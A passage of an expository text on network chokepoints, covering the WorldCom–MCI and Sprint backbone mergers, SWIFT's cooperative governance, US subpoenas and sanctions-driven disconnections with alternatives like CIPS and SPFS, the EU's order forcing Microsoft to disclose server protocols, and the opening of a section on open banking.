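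Customers could try to protect themselves by buying from two backbones, but in the model, customers who already do this make degradation more attractive to the large network. They can reach both networks whatever happens to the link between them, so the large network loses less by degrading it.

Crémer and colleagues assume that existing customers can't leave, which they acknowledge is too strong. They add that looser contracts would not necessarily help a small network, because a large one could also poach its customers. All three economists had advised GTE, a backbone owner that sued to stop WorldCom from merging with MCI, and the paper draws on that work. The regulators who examined the merger heard GTE's arguments, so their agreement with the model is not independent support for it.

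### WorldCom, MCI and Sprint

WorldCom agreed in November 1997 to merge with MCI, another of the four leading backbone companies. Robinson (1999), who directed merger enforcement at the US Justice Department, describes the department's view of the deal in *Network Effects in Telecommunications Mergers*. Robinson says that the large backbones had been roughly equal and dependent on one another, so each had reason to keep its links to the others in good order. The merged company would have needed the others far less than they needed it.

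The companies put their combined share at about 20%, but their calculation included the revenue of providers that only resold connections. The European Commission estimated the companies' share of revenue among the 16 possible top-level networks at 45–55%. The Justice Department's estimates ranged from 40% to 75%, depending on the measure.

The companies also argued that many large customers bought from two backbones and could move their traffic away from one that abused its position. Opponents replied that, for many of these customers, the two backbones were MCI and WorldCom. The European Commission expected the merged company to target its smallest competitors first, and noted that the company could degrade a link just by not upgrading it.

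Both authorities cleared the merger in July 1998 after MCI agreed to sell its entire Internet business. Cable & Wireless, a British telephone company, bought it for $1.75 billion, and WorldCom had to keep peering with it for five years. Apart from this guarantee, the authorities did not require any network to connect with another. They tried to keep the networks similar enough in size that their operators would want to connect. The condition on AOL and the Digital Markets Act instead let a dominant firm keep its size but require it to open its service.

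By 2000 the divested business's position had weakened, according to the European Commission, partly because customers believed that the transfer was incomplete. Cable & Wireless had already sued MCI WorldCom in March 1999, alleging that it had broken the agreement.

WorldCom then tried to buy Sprint. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues to Block WorldCom's Acquisition of Sprint* (2000) put WorldCom's share of Internet traffic at 37% and Sprint's at 16%. Together they would have had 53%, close to the half share at which the merged company in the model could gain by cutting off one rival. The combined company alone would have contributed 0.28 to the HHI, well above the American threshold of 0.18.

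The European Commission had more direct evidence of the imbalance. The merged company would have accounted for around 20% of other top-level networks' traffic, while they would have accounted for at most 5% of its traffic. WorldCom was already charging 20% to 100% more than most of its competitors without losing its lead.

The Commission also worried about future standards. Video calls and Internet telephony need packets to arrive promptly, and the industry had no agreed way to prioritize these packets between networks. The merged company could have developed its own method and offered it only on its own network, or to competitors that accepted its conditions. Video calls later became common on the ordinary Internet without priority between networks, so controlling the method mattered less than the Commission expected.

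The Justice Department sued on June 27, 2000, the Commission prohibited the merger a day later, and the companies abandoned it in July. They had told the Commission that they were withdrawing their notification, but it ruled anyway because they had not cancelled the merger agreement, as InternetNews reported in *European Commission Blocks WorldCom, Sprint Merger*. A European court annulled the prohibition in 2004, ruling that the Commission had lost the power to decide once the companies withdrew the notification. The court did not decide whether the economic reasoning was right.

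WorldCom and Sprint had also argued that the backbone was becoming less important because websites were storing copies of popular material closer to their readers and European networks were exchanging more traffic directly. The Commission answered that even the larger European networks still sent 50–80% of their traffic to the United States, and that they would still need a top-level network for whatever they could not reach by other means.

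### What happened to the backbone

No company monopolized the backbone. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 after an accounting fraud, and Verizon bought what was left of it in 2006. Cable & Wireless sold its American Internet business, including what it had bought from MCI, for about $155 million in 2004. Cogent, a competitor of Sprint, bought Sprint's wired network for one dollar in 2023, and the seller agreed to buy $700 million of services from Cogent as part of the deal.

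The price of transit fell steeply. William Norton, who spent years collecting prices from network operators, put the typical American price at $1,200 a month for each megabit per second in 1998 and 63 cents in 2015. By 2023 the lowest offers in the largest cities were under 10 cents. About a dozen networks can still reach the whole Internet without buying transit, close to the 16 that the Commission counted in 1998.

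This is a weak test of what Crémer and colleagues predicted for a dominant network. Regulators stopped WorldCom from absorbing either competitor's backbone, so nobody knows whether a company with half the traffic would have degraded its links. Their prediction that large networks of similar size would stay connected is easier to check, and it has mostly held, apart from occasional disputes. In October 2005, for example, Level 3 stopped peering with Cogent, and some customers of each could no longer reach some customers of the other. Level 3 restored the link within days.

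WorldCom and Sprint were right that the backbone was becoming less important, though their claim was premature. Google, Netflix and Meta built their own networks and put servers with copies of popular videos and pages inside or next to the networks of access providers, the companies that sell Internet connections to households. Smaller sites rent a similar service from a content delivery network such as Akamai or Cloudflare. A popular film now usually reaches the viewer from a nearby server without crossing anyone's backbone.

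A few very large companies send much of the Internet's data. Sandvine, which sells equipment for managing network traffic, estimated that Google, Meta, Netflix, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft accounted for 57% of Internet traffic in 2021 and 48% in 2022. TeleGeography, a research firm that tracks undersea cables, found that content companies used less than 10% of international capacity before 2012 and about 70% by the early 2020s.

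TCP/IP helped them do this, because a search engine or a film service could build a network and connect it under the same technical rules as a telephone company. Few others could afford to build one. By 2025 about a fifth of all websites used Cloudflare, a delivery network, and a fault there on November 18 that year made ChatGPT and X unavailable to many people. Cloudflare does not have exclusive control in Nottingham's sense, because websites can move to another delivery network, but many depend on it at any one time.

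Bargaining over connections has continued, often with access providers on one side. In late 2013 the links carrying Netflix's video into the network of Comcast, the largest American access provider, became congested, and Netflix's average speed on Comcast fell by 27% between October and January. In February 2014 Netflix agreed to pay Comcast for a direct connection, and speeds recovered within weeks. Each company blamed the other for the congestion. Comcast had the stronger position because many of its subscribers had no good alternative for fast home Internet, and Netflix could reach them at home only through Comcast, whichever backbone it used.

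## SWIFT: the banks' shared messaging network

The backbone companies competed to carry Internet traffic, but banks founded a single organization to carry their international messages, which they owned together and all used. The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT, now styled Swift) connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories, according to ADP. Its founders wanted to avoid depending on any one bank, and they succeeded, but banks everywhere came to depend on SWIFT. Governments have used this dependence to search its records and to cut off other countries' banks from the network.

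### Telex and the choice of a cooperative

Before SWIFT, banks sent most international payment instructions by telex, a public network of teleprinters that ran at about eight characters a second. Senders wrote in free text, so a clerk at the receiving bank had to interpret each message before a typist copied it onto a form. To prove that an instruction was genuine, the sender calculated a code by hand from the currency, the amount and a set of printed tables, and the recipient repeated the calculation. Scott and Zachariadis explain in *The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT)* that one cross-border transaction often took more than ten telex messages. They also describe a busy morning in the 1960s when Citibank's London office could not complete payments and had to call a chimney sweep because forms had jammed in the vacuum tube between two floors.

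Large banks responded by building private networks. First National City Bank of New York, later renamed Citibank, developed MARTI, a system with its own message format, and hoped that other banks would adopt it. MARTI could have solved the problems with telex, but the other banks would have had to rely on a competitor for an essential service.

The banks preferred to build a messaging network together. In 1971, 68 banks from 11 countries sponsored two studies, one of the technology and one of the legal form. On May 3, 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT as a cooperative under Belgian law. Its headquarters were near Brussels because New York and London were rivals. The network opened in 1977 with 518 institutions from 22 countries, according to Swift's *Our story*.

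In Katz and Shapiro's model, a leader with a large network resists compatibility. Citibank had a head start in technology but lacked such a network. A former Citigroup executive told Scott and Zachariadis that the 20 largest international banks did about 60% of their transactions with one another. A fairly small group could therefore get most of the benefit of a shared format by agreeing on one, but no member could get much of it alone. Citibank took part in the joint project and kept developing its own system in case the project failed.

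*Origins and Development of SWIFT, 1973–2009* (Scott and Zachariadis, 2012) describes how the cooperative divided control among its members. They received shares according to how much they used the network, lent SWIFT money with each share, and elected its board. Heavy users have more say, but no bank has close to a majority. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP and A2A, is also run by its members, though under different rules.

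### How a payment crosses a border

Suppose a coffee roaster in Lyon owes an exporter in Nairobi $10,000. Their banks hold no accounts with each other, but both have dollar accounts at the same bank in New York. The New York bank is a correspondent bank, which means it holds accounts for other banks and makes payments for them.

The Lyon bank takes the equivalent of $10,000 in euros from the roaster's account. It then sends a SWIFT message asking the New York bank to pay the Nairobi bank. The New York bank moves $10,000, less any fee, from the Lyon bank's account to the Nairobi bank's and sends the Nairobi bank a second SWIFT message that identifies the exporter. The Nairobi bank then credits the exporter. If the Lyon and Nairobi banks had used different correspondents, those correspondents would have settled through an American payment system, either the Federal Reserve's Fedwire or CHIPS,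 which large banks own.

SWIFT carries messages between banks but does not hold their money, so the European Central Bank (2007) describes it as a messaging provider and not a payment system. The ECB and the central banks of the Group of Ten, a set of large economies, oversee SWIFT's security, reliability and governance. Users sent an average of 42 million messages a day in 2021, according to Corporate Executives' *Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT)*, and the average passed 50 million in 2024. Many of these messages concern securities trades, so these figures are not a count of payments.

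The roaster's payment needed a message format that every bank's computers could process, an operator to carry the messages, and a correspondent bank to hold the accounts. Control over each can become concentrated independently.

SWIFT's older message format, known as MT, put information into short coded fields, and a name and address often shared a few lines of text. Sanctions-screening software could not easily distinguish "Cuba" the country from "Cuba" in a street name. ISO 20022, an international standard first published in 2004, labels each item separately, so the town, the country and the invoice number each have their own field. SWIFT began carrying cross-border payments in this format in March 2023 and stopped supporting the old one for most payment instructions between banks in November 2025, apart from a conversion service for banks that had not switched in time.

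Anyone may use ISO 20022 without joining SWIFT, and Fedwire and the European Central Bank's payment system have adopted it. SWIFT still has influence over the standard, because it maintains the official register of ISO 20022 messages and could set a deadline that thousands of banks had to meet. Scott and Zachariadis report that large corporations complained in the 1990s that SWIFT controlled both the network and the standards, and believed this put banks' priorities ahead of their own.

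### Who could join

At first only banks could be members. In 1987 they voted to admit securities brokers, exchanges and clearing institutions, but they kept fund managers out until 1992. The banks were deciding whether their competitors could use a network those competitors increasingly needed.

La Poste, the French post office, also offered banking services and applied to join. SWIFT refused because La Poste was not a traditional bank. La Poste complained to the European Commission, which found that SWIFT ran the only network able to connect banks anywhere in the world. Refusing access was, in the Commission's words, "tantamount to a de facto exclusion from the market for international transfers". The Commission also found that SWIFT's admission criteria were unjustified and that SWIFT had applied them in a discriminatory way.

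SWIFT disagreed, but in 1997 it undertook to admit any institution that met the European Monetary Institute's criteria for joining a domestic payment system, and to create a category of users who did not own shares. The Commission then suspended its action. This settled who could use the network. European law later dealt separately with access to the data in customers' accounts.

The undertaking helped La Poste and institutions like it, but also made SWIFT harder to avoid. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that open access brought in more institutions, which increased the network's value to existing members and made them less likely to leave. An access rule can thus stop incumbents from shutting out competitors while making more firms depend on one operator. In the 1990s this looked like a good trade-off because a cooperative under Belgian law seemed unlikely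 to abuse its position, but governments later put pressure on SWIFT.

### The US Treasury's subpoenas

SWIFT's leaders saw part of the danger early. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked about using SWIFT's data to trace illegal funds. SWIFT replied that it only carried messages, as a telephone company carries calls, and that investigators should go to the banks. But it agreed to add a mandatory field to its payment messages for the sender's details.

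After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury sent SWIFT subpoenas, legally binding demands for records. SWIFT could hardly refuse, because it kept a full copy of its data at a centre in Virginia. It negotiated limits that allowed the Treasury to search the records only for terrorism investigations and required it to accept audits. The programme stayed secret until American newspapers revealed it in June 2006.

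European authorities disagreed about whether SWIFT had acted lawfully. In 2006, the Belgian privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had not fully complied with European data protection law. SWIFT objected and told the European Parliament that governments had to decide where to draw the line between security and privacy. Swift (2008) announced that the commission had reversed its view after a longer review, finding that SWIFT had been obliged to obey the subpoenas.

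SWIFT meanwhile rebuilt its network so that messages between European banks would stay in Europe. This took them out of the Treasury's direct reach and gave Europe a say over American access. In 2010 the European Union agreed to keep supplying data under new safeguards, with its police agency, Europol, checking each American request. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 raised suspicions that American intelligence was taking the data by other means. Agence Europe's *Commission will not call for TFTP suspension* (2013) reports that the European Commission declined to suspend the agreement, saying it had no evidence of illegal access.

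### Cutting off Iranian and Russian banks

Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions used SWIFT in 2010. An American advocacy group, United Against Nuclear Iran, campaigned for their removal, and in February 2012 a US Senate committee backed a bill that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself. The European Union, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, then banned messaging services for the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT is a Belgian company, so it had to comply. Its chief executive called the disconnection "an extraordinary and unprecedented step" (Swift, 2012).

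The disconnection made it much harder for Iranian banks to arrange foreign payments, but it is hard to say how much damage it did by itself, because a European oil embargo and American sanctions on Iran's central bank came into force within months. Farrell and Newman write that restoring access to SWIFT was one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear talks, but in the interview they quote, Iran's foreign minister refers to sanctions in general.

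The nuclear agreement let the banks return in early 2016. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the agreement and threatened SWIFT with sanctions if it kept serving certain Iranian banks. The European Union opposed this and forbade European companies to comply with the American measures. SWIFT suspended the banks anyway, calling this "regrettable" but necessary for the stability of the wider financial system. niepelt.ch's *SWIFT’s Response to the U.S. Iran Sanctions Threat* points out that obeying the United States exposed SWIFT to punishment in Europe. SWIFT evidently feared American sanctions more. Those sanctions could have reached its directors, who worked for banks that needed access to dollars.

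Disconnecting Russian banks had far more support in Europe. Days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Commission and its allies committed to removing selected Russian banks (Cointelegraph, *European Commission to remove Russian banks from SWIFT cross-border network*). Seven banks lost access in March. Sberbank, Russia's largest, and two others followed in June. Gazprombank kept its connection because European companies were still paying it for gas.

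A bank without SWIFT can still send instructions by other networks or even by email, if another bank will act on them. In July 2025 the European Union replaced its ban on providing messaging services to certain banks with a ban on nearly all transactions with those banks, and added 22 more, bringing the total to 45. The change suggests that the messaging ban had left some payments possible.

### Farrell and Newman's argument

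Farrell and Newman use SWIFT as one of their two main examples of how a network that businesses built for efficiency can become a tool of state power. They argue that new participants tend to connect to whichever point already has the most connections, because it is the most useful, and this adds to its advantage. Eventually nobody can leave without persuading many others to leave too. A few hubs then carry most of the traffic, and they are mostly in rich countries, above all the United States.

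A state with legal authority over a hub can exploit the same two effects that Nottingham describes for private companies. It can obtain information that others send through the hub (the panopticon effect), as the Treasury did with SWIFT's records. It can also restrict and punish their use of the hub (the chokepoint effect), as happened to the Iranian banks. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which "an actor" can exploit its position in a network, so the definition can include companies as well as states.

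Even a state with a hub on its territory needs laws and agencies that let it use the hub. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT with the Internet, where the United States could demand data from American companies but had neither the legal power nor much wish to cut off whole countries. They expected that the United States and Europe could use SWIFT as a chokepoint when the two agreed, but that the United States might struggle to do so against determined European opposition.

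SWIFT's 2018 decision fits this last point poorly. European law applied directly to SWIFT, and European governments opposed the suspension, but the United States still got what it wanted. Authority over the hub's most important users seems to have worked about as well as authority over the hub itself. However, Europe's opposition may not have been determined enough, since the European Union never punished SWIFT for complying.

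Farrell and Newman set out to rebut the more optimistic view of the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. Keohane and Nye accepted that the United States looked like the centre of many global networks, but argued that there were several possible hubs and that lopsided networks would even out as others filled the gaps. If so, each use of a chokepoint weakens it, because the target and every government that fears being next then have a reason to build an alternative.

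The two sides disagree mainly about time. Farrell and Newman say hubs resist change in the short and medium term, but they accept that networks may change later. They also describe their two cases as a check on whether their argument is plausible. Both cases have strong hubs, so they can't show how often such hubs arise. The Internet backbone ended up with about a dozen top-level networks and no single owner. Keohane and Nye's prediction is easier to check against SWIFT, because two large countries have spent about a decade building alternatives.

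### CIPS and SPFS

China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) opened in October 2015. Unlike SWIFT, it settles payments in yuan as well as carrying messages, so its closest American counterpart is CHIPS. Direct participants hold accounts in the system, and other banks reach it through them. By mid-2025 it had about 175 direct participants and 1,500 indirect ones.

The value of payments through CIPS rose from about 80 trillion yuan in 2021 to 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion) in 2024. CHIPS settles that much in less than three weeks. CIPS handled 8.2 million payments in 2024, while SWIFT carried more than 50 million messages on an average day. These two counts are only loosely comparable because SWIFT's includes messages about securities and can include several messages for a single payment.

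CIPS also depends partly on SWIFT. CIPS messages have used ISO 20022 from the start, and direct participants can exchange them over China's own network. But foreign banks that are indirect participants often use SWIFT to send instructions to a direct participant, which then enters the payment into CIPS. A widely repeated estimate from 2022 is that about 80% of CIPS payments involved a SWIFT message, and there is no good public figure for how far this has changed since. CIPS's operator also owns a small stake in a company that SWIFT set up in Beijing in 2021 to run its local network.

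Russia's System for Transfer of Financial Messages (SPFS) is a closer substitute for SWIFT because, like SWIFT, it carries messages but does not settle payments. The Bank of Russia began building it in 2014, when Western politicians proposed disconnecting Russian banks from SWIFT over the annexation of Crimea. SPFS can carry messages in SWIFT's formats, which spared banks some of the work of adapting their software. At the end of 2023 it had 557 participants, including 159 foreign ones from 20 countries.

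Within Russia, SPFS let banks keep sending one another instructions after the disconnections of 2022, and since October 2023 the Bank of Russia has not allowed them to use SWIFT for domestic transfers. Abroad, Western governments have made joining SPFS risky. The European Union barred EU banks operating outside Russia from connecting to it in June 2024, and that November the US Treasury warned that it could impose sanctions on foreign banks that joined.

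Europe's attempt to get around American pressure fared worse. In 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom founded INSTEX, a company meant to let European and Iranian firms trade by offsetting what they owed one another, so no money had to move between Europe and Iran. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

Exclusion from SWIFT has produced some fragmentation, most of it around Russia. Before the invasion, Russia was paid for most of its exports in dollars and euros, but by the end of 2023 it was paid mostly in yuan and roubles. Some of CIPS's growth must come from this trade. China was also promoting the yuan for its own reasons, so it is hard to say how much of the growth is due to sanctions. SWIFT's traffic kept rising over the same years, and few banks that could still use it have left.

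This gives Keohane and Nye a little support. Countries that fear exclusion have built alternatives that would make a future disconnection of Chinese banks less damaging to payments in yuan. But for now these alternatives are mainly backups, and most international banks still need SWIFT.

### Control over the format, the network and the accounts

Control is least concentrated in the message format. China uses ISO 20022 without needing SWIFT's permission, and Russia could copy SWIFT's older formats. A common format makes leaving a network cheaper, because a bank can keep much of its software when it connects to another one. So far this has mostly helped banks that had to leave, because any other bank that left alone would lose contact with thousands of institutions.

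The network operator is much more concentrated. SWIFT has no rival of similar reach, though thousands of institutions own it and no bank dominates its board. Joint ownership has protected members from one another fairly well. Fees have fallen over the decades, and no bank ever gained the position that Citibank wanted for MARTI. Joint ownership has given members little protection from governments, because SWIFT has to obey the law wherever it operates and a large country can threaten its owners' businesses.

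Correspondent banks may matter more than either. The dollar accounts in the Lyon example were in New York, under American law, and the United States could have blocked that payment even if SWIFT had never existed. Iran's experience after 2016 supports this. Its banks had returned to SWIFT, but most large European banks still refused to handle Iranian payments. They remembered that BNP Paribas had agreed in 2014 to pay $8.9 billion for moving dollars on behalf of Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients.

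This weakens Farrell and Newman's use of SWIFT as an example more than it weakens their theory. They mention dollar clearing as another network of the same kind, and it may be the main chokepoint. SWIFT still matters because its records cover payments in many currencies, and disconnecting a bank from it obstructs payments in euros or yen that never pass through an American bank.

Correspondent banking has also become more concentrated. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that the number of active correspondent relationships fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, while the value of payments rose. Large banks were closing accounts for banks in small or risky countries, where the fees did not cover the cost of checking customers and the possible fines. A small bank in the Pacific may therefore struggle to find a bank that will hold dollars for it,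 even if it is a full member of SWIFT and its software handles ISO 20022.

Russia's trade with China met the same obstacle. In December 2023 the United States threatened to take away correspondent accounts from foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. During 2024 many Chinese banks delayed or refused payments from Russia, including payments in yuan. They could have settled the yuan payments through CIPS without using SWIFT, but they did not want to lose their accounts in New York.

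## Microsoft's server protocols: disclosure ordered by the European Union

Companies that sold office servers in the late 1990s needed them to work with Windows PCs, but there was no public standard like ISO 20022 to rely on, and Microsoft kept some of the necessary protocols secret. In March 2004, the European Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose them, but Microsoft's main remaining competitor could not use them until nearly four years later.

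### What an office server has to do

A work group server stores an office's shared files, runs its printers and keeps track of who may use them. Suppose Maria types her password on a Windows PC. The PC contacts a server called the domain controller, which confirms her identity and looks up the groups she belongs to, such as the accounts department. When she opens a spreadsheet on another server, that server uses this information to check whether she may read it.

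TCP/IP delivers the data between these machines, but they also have to follow Microsoft's rules for log-in, file sharing and printing. A competitor's server that followed only some of these rules might make Maria log in twice, or force the office to keep a second list of users.

Competitors at first found ways around the problem. Novell studied how Windows behaved and wrote a program that let offices manage a Windows NT network from Novell's directory of users. Sun Microsystems sold a product that let its servers act as domain controllers, using code that Microsoft had licensed to AT&T. According to the court judgment reprinted in *Full text* (Fortt, 2007), neither product worked with Windows 2000, which stored user accounts in a new directory called Active Directory.

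Sun asked Microsoft in September 1998 for the information it needed to work with Active Directory. A Microsoft vice-president replied that published material already covered this and suggested that Sun attend a developers' conference in Denver. Sun complained to the European Commission that December.

### The Commission's case

Microsoft had more than 90% of the market for PC operating systems. The Commission concluded that Microsoft was using this position to take over the server market, because customers were choosing Windows servers for their connection to Windows PCs rather than their quality. Competitors would then find it hard to win those customers back, since the customers' technicians would have trained on Windows.

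The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million, a fine that also covered its bundling of Windows Media Player with Windows. It gave the company 120 days to offer the protocol specifications on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and required it to keep them up to date. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24.03.2004* (2004) distinguishes a specification, which describes what software must achieve, from an implementation, the code that runs. Microsoft had to disclose only the specifications, so competitors still had to write their own code.

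The market figures came mostly from the research firm IDC and cover servers that cost less than $25,000:

| Operating system | Tasks counted | Earlier share of units | Share in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Windows | All | 25.4% (1996) | 64.9% |
| Novell NetWare | File and print | 33.3% (2000) | 23.6% |
| Linux | File and print | 5.1% (2000) | 4.8% |

The Commission put Microsoft's share of work group servers at 60% or more. A 60% share alone adds 0.36 to the HHI, which is twice the American threshold for high concentration.

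These figures don't show that secrecy caused Microsoft's growth. Some of that growth came before Windows 2000, while competitors' workarounds still worked. Customer surveys commissioned by Microsoft are better evidence. IT managers rated competing servers above Windows on features they cared about, including reliability and security, yet their organizations were moving to Windows. Microsoft replied that Windows beat NetWare and Linux in 10 of the survey's 13 categories. The Commission answered that one category was compatibility with Windows, and that the count gave minor features the same weight as important ones.

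In the Commission's 2003 survey, Linux servers handled files and printing for fewer than 6% of the PCs covered. Organizations generally used Linux for jobs that depend on public protocols, such as websites and firewalls. This fits the Commission's theory, although Linux had other advantages on the web, such as being cheap to run on many machines.

Good servers make Windows PCs more useful, so Microsoft's reason for wanting competing servers to work badly is less obvious. *Leveraging Monopoly Power by Degrading Interoperability* (Genakos, Kühn and Van Reenen, 2011) proposes that controlling servers let Microsoft charge different customers different amounts. With a single price for Windows on PCs, Microsoft can't charge more to the organizations that value Windows most. If those organizations also buy more servers, a high server price collects more from them, provided that no competitor undercuts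 it. The paper estimates that Microsoft did have an incentive to reduce interoperability, especially around 2000. This estimate doesn't measure what the Commission's order achieved.

### When a company must disclose

The European Court of First Instance upheld this part of the decision on September 17, 2007. Even a dominant company may normally refuse to license its intellectual property. The court held that a refusal can be illegal if it meets three conditions:

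- The company is withholding something indispensable for competing in a neighbouring market.
- The refusal is likely to eliminate all effective competition in that market.
- The refusal prevents the appearance of a new product for which there is potential demand.

The company can still defend itself by showing an objective justification.

On the first condition, Microsoft listed five other ways to connect servers with Windows, such as using public standards or installing extra software on every PC. The court found that competitors' servers needed to connect with Windows as well as Microsoft's own servers did, and that none of the five methods allowed this. On the second condition, the court held that the Commission could act before competitors had disappeared, and that a marginal presence in a few niches did not count as effective competition.

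The third condition was the hardest to fit to the facts. In an earlier case, broadcasters in Ireland and the United Kingdom had withheld their programme listings, so nobody could publish a complete weekly television guide. That guide would have been a new product, whereas Sun and Novell already sold servers. The court accepted that it was enough for Microsoft to have held back technical development, because competitors had less reason to improve servers that would not work properly with Windows. This makes the condition much easier to meet, since most competitors can promise an improvement. Madero-Villarejo, then a director in the Commission's competition department, nonetheless expected such orders to remain exceptional (*The Microsoft Case*, 2009).

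The court reviewed the Commission's more complex economic findings only for manifest error, so it could uphold them as defensible even if it would not have reached them itself.

### The investment objection

Microsoft argued that it had invested heavily in its protocols and that forced disclosure would "eliminate future incentives to invest in the creation of more intellectual property". It added that competitors would wait to see what they could license instead of developing their own technology.

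The court answered that Microsoft had to prove this and had offered only vague, theoretical arguments. Competitors could not clone Windows from the specifications, so they would still have to compete on speed, security and ease of use. Software companies commonly publish such information because it makes their products more valuable. Microsoft had done so too until it was well established in the server market, and Google later did something similar with Google Talk.

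Microsoft was also already licensing its PC-to-server protocols under a settlement with the US government, and had told the Commission that it had noticed no effect on its incentives. It objected that the American obligation lasted five years and did not cover server-to-server protocols, while the European one had no end date. The court saw no obvious reason to expect the European obligation to have a different effect.

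The objection is weaker for protocols than for most inventions. Sun wanted Microsoft's protocols because nearly every office PC used them, whether or not they were well designed. Their value to competitors came largely from Windows' market share, and Microsoft would keep the revenue from Windows after disclosing them. But some of the protocols may have contained innovations. The court assumed that intellectual property rights covered them and did not assess how inventive they were.

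In February 2008 Microsoft announced that it would publish the information online free of charge. Madero-Villarejo calls this proof that the Commission was right about incentives, but it is weak proof because Microsoft had lost in court five months earlier and made the announcement days before the Commission imposed another large penalty.

### From the order to a usable licence

In December 2004, the court refused Microsoft's request to suspend the order during its appeal. The next dispute was over whether competitors could build anything from Microsoft's documentation. The Commission had appointed the computer scientist Neil Barrett, from a list Microsoft suggested, to check the documentation. In *Freeing up the Windows workgroup protocols* (2007), Tridgell recalls that Microsoft announced several times that it had complied, but the Commission disagreed each time, based on Barrett's evaluation.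 Tridgell is the original developer of Samba, free software that lets Linux and UNIX machines act as Windows file and print servers.

In November 2005 the Commission threatened to fine Microsoft daily from December 15. The documentation was still incomplete on June 20, 2006, according to the European Commission's *12 juli* (2006), so the Commission fined Microsoft €1.5 million for each of 187 days. In its *Statement on July 12 Fine Announced by European Commission* (2006), Microsoft blamed a lack of clarity in the original decision and said it had made good-faith efforts for two years. The Commission replied that the obligations had been specific from the start.

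The second dispute was about price. Microsoft at first wanted 2.98% of a competitor's revenue from the product for the information alone, and 3.87% for a patent licence. Neelie Kroes, the competition commissioner, said that such a price "effectively rendered the offer of the information pointless", as Out-Law reported. On October 22, 2007, a month after losing in court, Microsoft replaced the royalty on the information with a single payment of €10,000. In February 2008, the Commission penalized Microsoft for the 488 days before the change. According to Agence Europe's *2008 Microsoft penalty payment upheld but reduced* (2012), a court reduced that penalty in 2012 because the Commission had let Microsoft restrict open-source distribution until the 2007 judgment.

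| Date | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | €497 million | Withholding the protocols; bundling Media Player |
| July 2006 | €280.5 million | Incomplete documentation |
| February 2008 | €899 million, later cut to €860 million | Unreasonable prices |

Microsoft's fines came to about €1.64 billion in the end. It spent more on settling with its opponents during the appeal, about $3.6 billion by Tridgell's estimate. Sun and Novell were among those that settled, and both then stopped helping the Commission.

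Samba remained, and a per-copy royalty would have excluded it. Anyone may copy and share free software without paying, so Samba's developers could not collect a fee for every copy. The flat fee removed this obstacle, but other terms of the October licence still worried them. Barrett put Tridgell in touch with Microsoft's licensing chief, and the two sides worked through eight drafts in a few weeks.

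They reached an agreement on December 20, 2007, which Tridgell describes in *The PFIF Agreement* (2007). A new non-profit foundation paid the €10,000 once, and developers could read the documentation by becoming its subcontractors. They had to keep the documents confidential but could publish the code they wrote from them. Microsoft also listed the patents that might apply and promised not to enforce any others against software that used these protocols. The developers therefore had to avoid only the listed patents, which the agreement did not license to them. The agreement ran for five years, and the foundation could keep the documents it had received.

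### What happened to the competitors

More than nine years passed between Sun's first letter and the Samba agreement. By then, Novell had lost much of its market. It ended general support for NetWare in 2010 and sold itself to another software company the following year. Oracle bought Sun in 2010. Sun had gained access to some of Microsoft's technology through its own settlement in 2004, but its servers made no visible comeback in offices. Sun had wider financial troubles, so the lack of a visible comeback doesn't show that earlier access would have been useless.

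No good public data series covers work group servers after 2003. In IDC's figures for servers of all kinds, Windows machines rose from about a third of spending in 2005 to close to half by the end of 2012, mainly by taking share from UNIX.

The order contributed little to Linux becoming the usual choice for websites and later for cloud computing. Linux was already strong on the web before 2004, and a web server doesn't need Microsoft's log-in or file-sharing protocols. Many offices also moved their files and email to online services run by Google, Microsoft and others. Microsoft now sells an online successor to Active Directory that runs on Microsoft's own computers. A company can't replace that service just by learning how an office server communicates with a PC.

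Samba benefited most clearly. In December 2012 it released its first version that could act as an Active Directory domain controller. Its developers had used Microsoft's documentation to write it. Many of the storage devices sold to small offices also use Samba to share files with Windows PCs, but Samba could share files long before 2007, so the order explains only part of its success. In a 2012 statement republished by MediaLaws, the Commission credited its enforcement with "a range of innovative products" that it said would not otherwise have existed, but it did not name any.

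The order seems to have come too late to affect market share much. The Commission took more than five years to prove an abuse and almost four more to get usable terms, while customers kept buying servers. The Digital Markets Act tries to shorten this process by setting duties in advance.

Even with a complete specification, Samba's developers still had years of programming and testing to do, and they have to keep up as Windows changes. But a finished Samba server needs no further permission from Microsoft. It exchanges messages with Windows PCs inside the office, where Microsoft cannot see them or refuse to deliver them. BirdyChat's connection to WhatsApp, by contrast, works only as long as Meta's servers deliver the messages.

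## Open banking: data access ordered by law

An app that tracks people's spending needs new data from their banks every day. Unlike a Samba server, it therefore depends on the banks' computers for as long as it operates. Open banking gives outside companies access to a customer's bank data when the customer agrees. The United Kingdom and the European Union have required banks to provide this access for free since 2018. The United States adopted a similar rule in 2024, but a court has stopped the responsible agency from enforcing it, and JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, now charges for access.

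### How an app reads a bank account

Suppose Priya wants a budgeting app to read her account at Barclays. The app sends her to Barclays' own app, where she logs in, sees what data the budgeting app has requested, and approves the request. Barclays then issues a token, a code that works only for her account and only for what she approved. Whenever the budgeting app needs new data, it calls Barclays' API with the token and a digital certificate showing that the request comes from a licensed company. Barclays checks both and returns her balance and transactions in an agreed format.

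Payments work in much the same way. If Priya pays a shop this way, the shop's payment company sends Barclays the amount and the shop's account number. She approves the payment in the Barclays app, and Barclays transfers the money straight from her account. No card network takes part, so Visa and Mastercard earn nothing from the sale.

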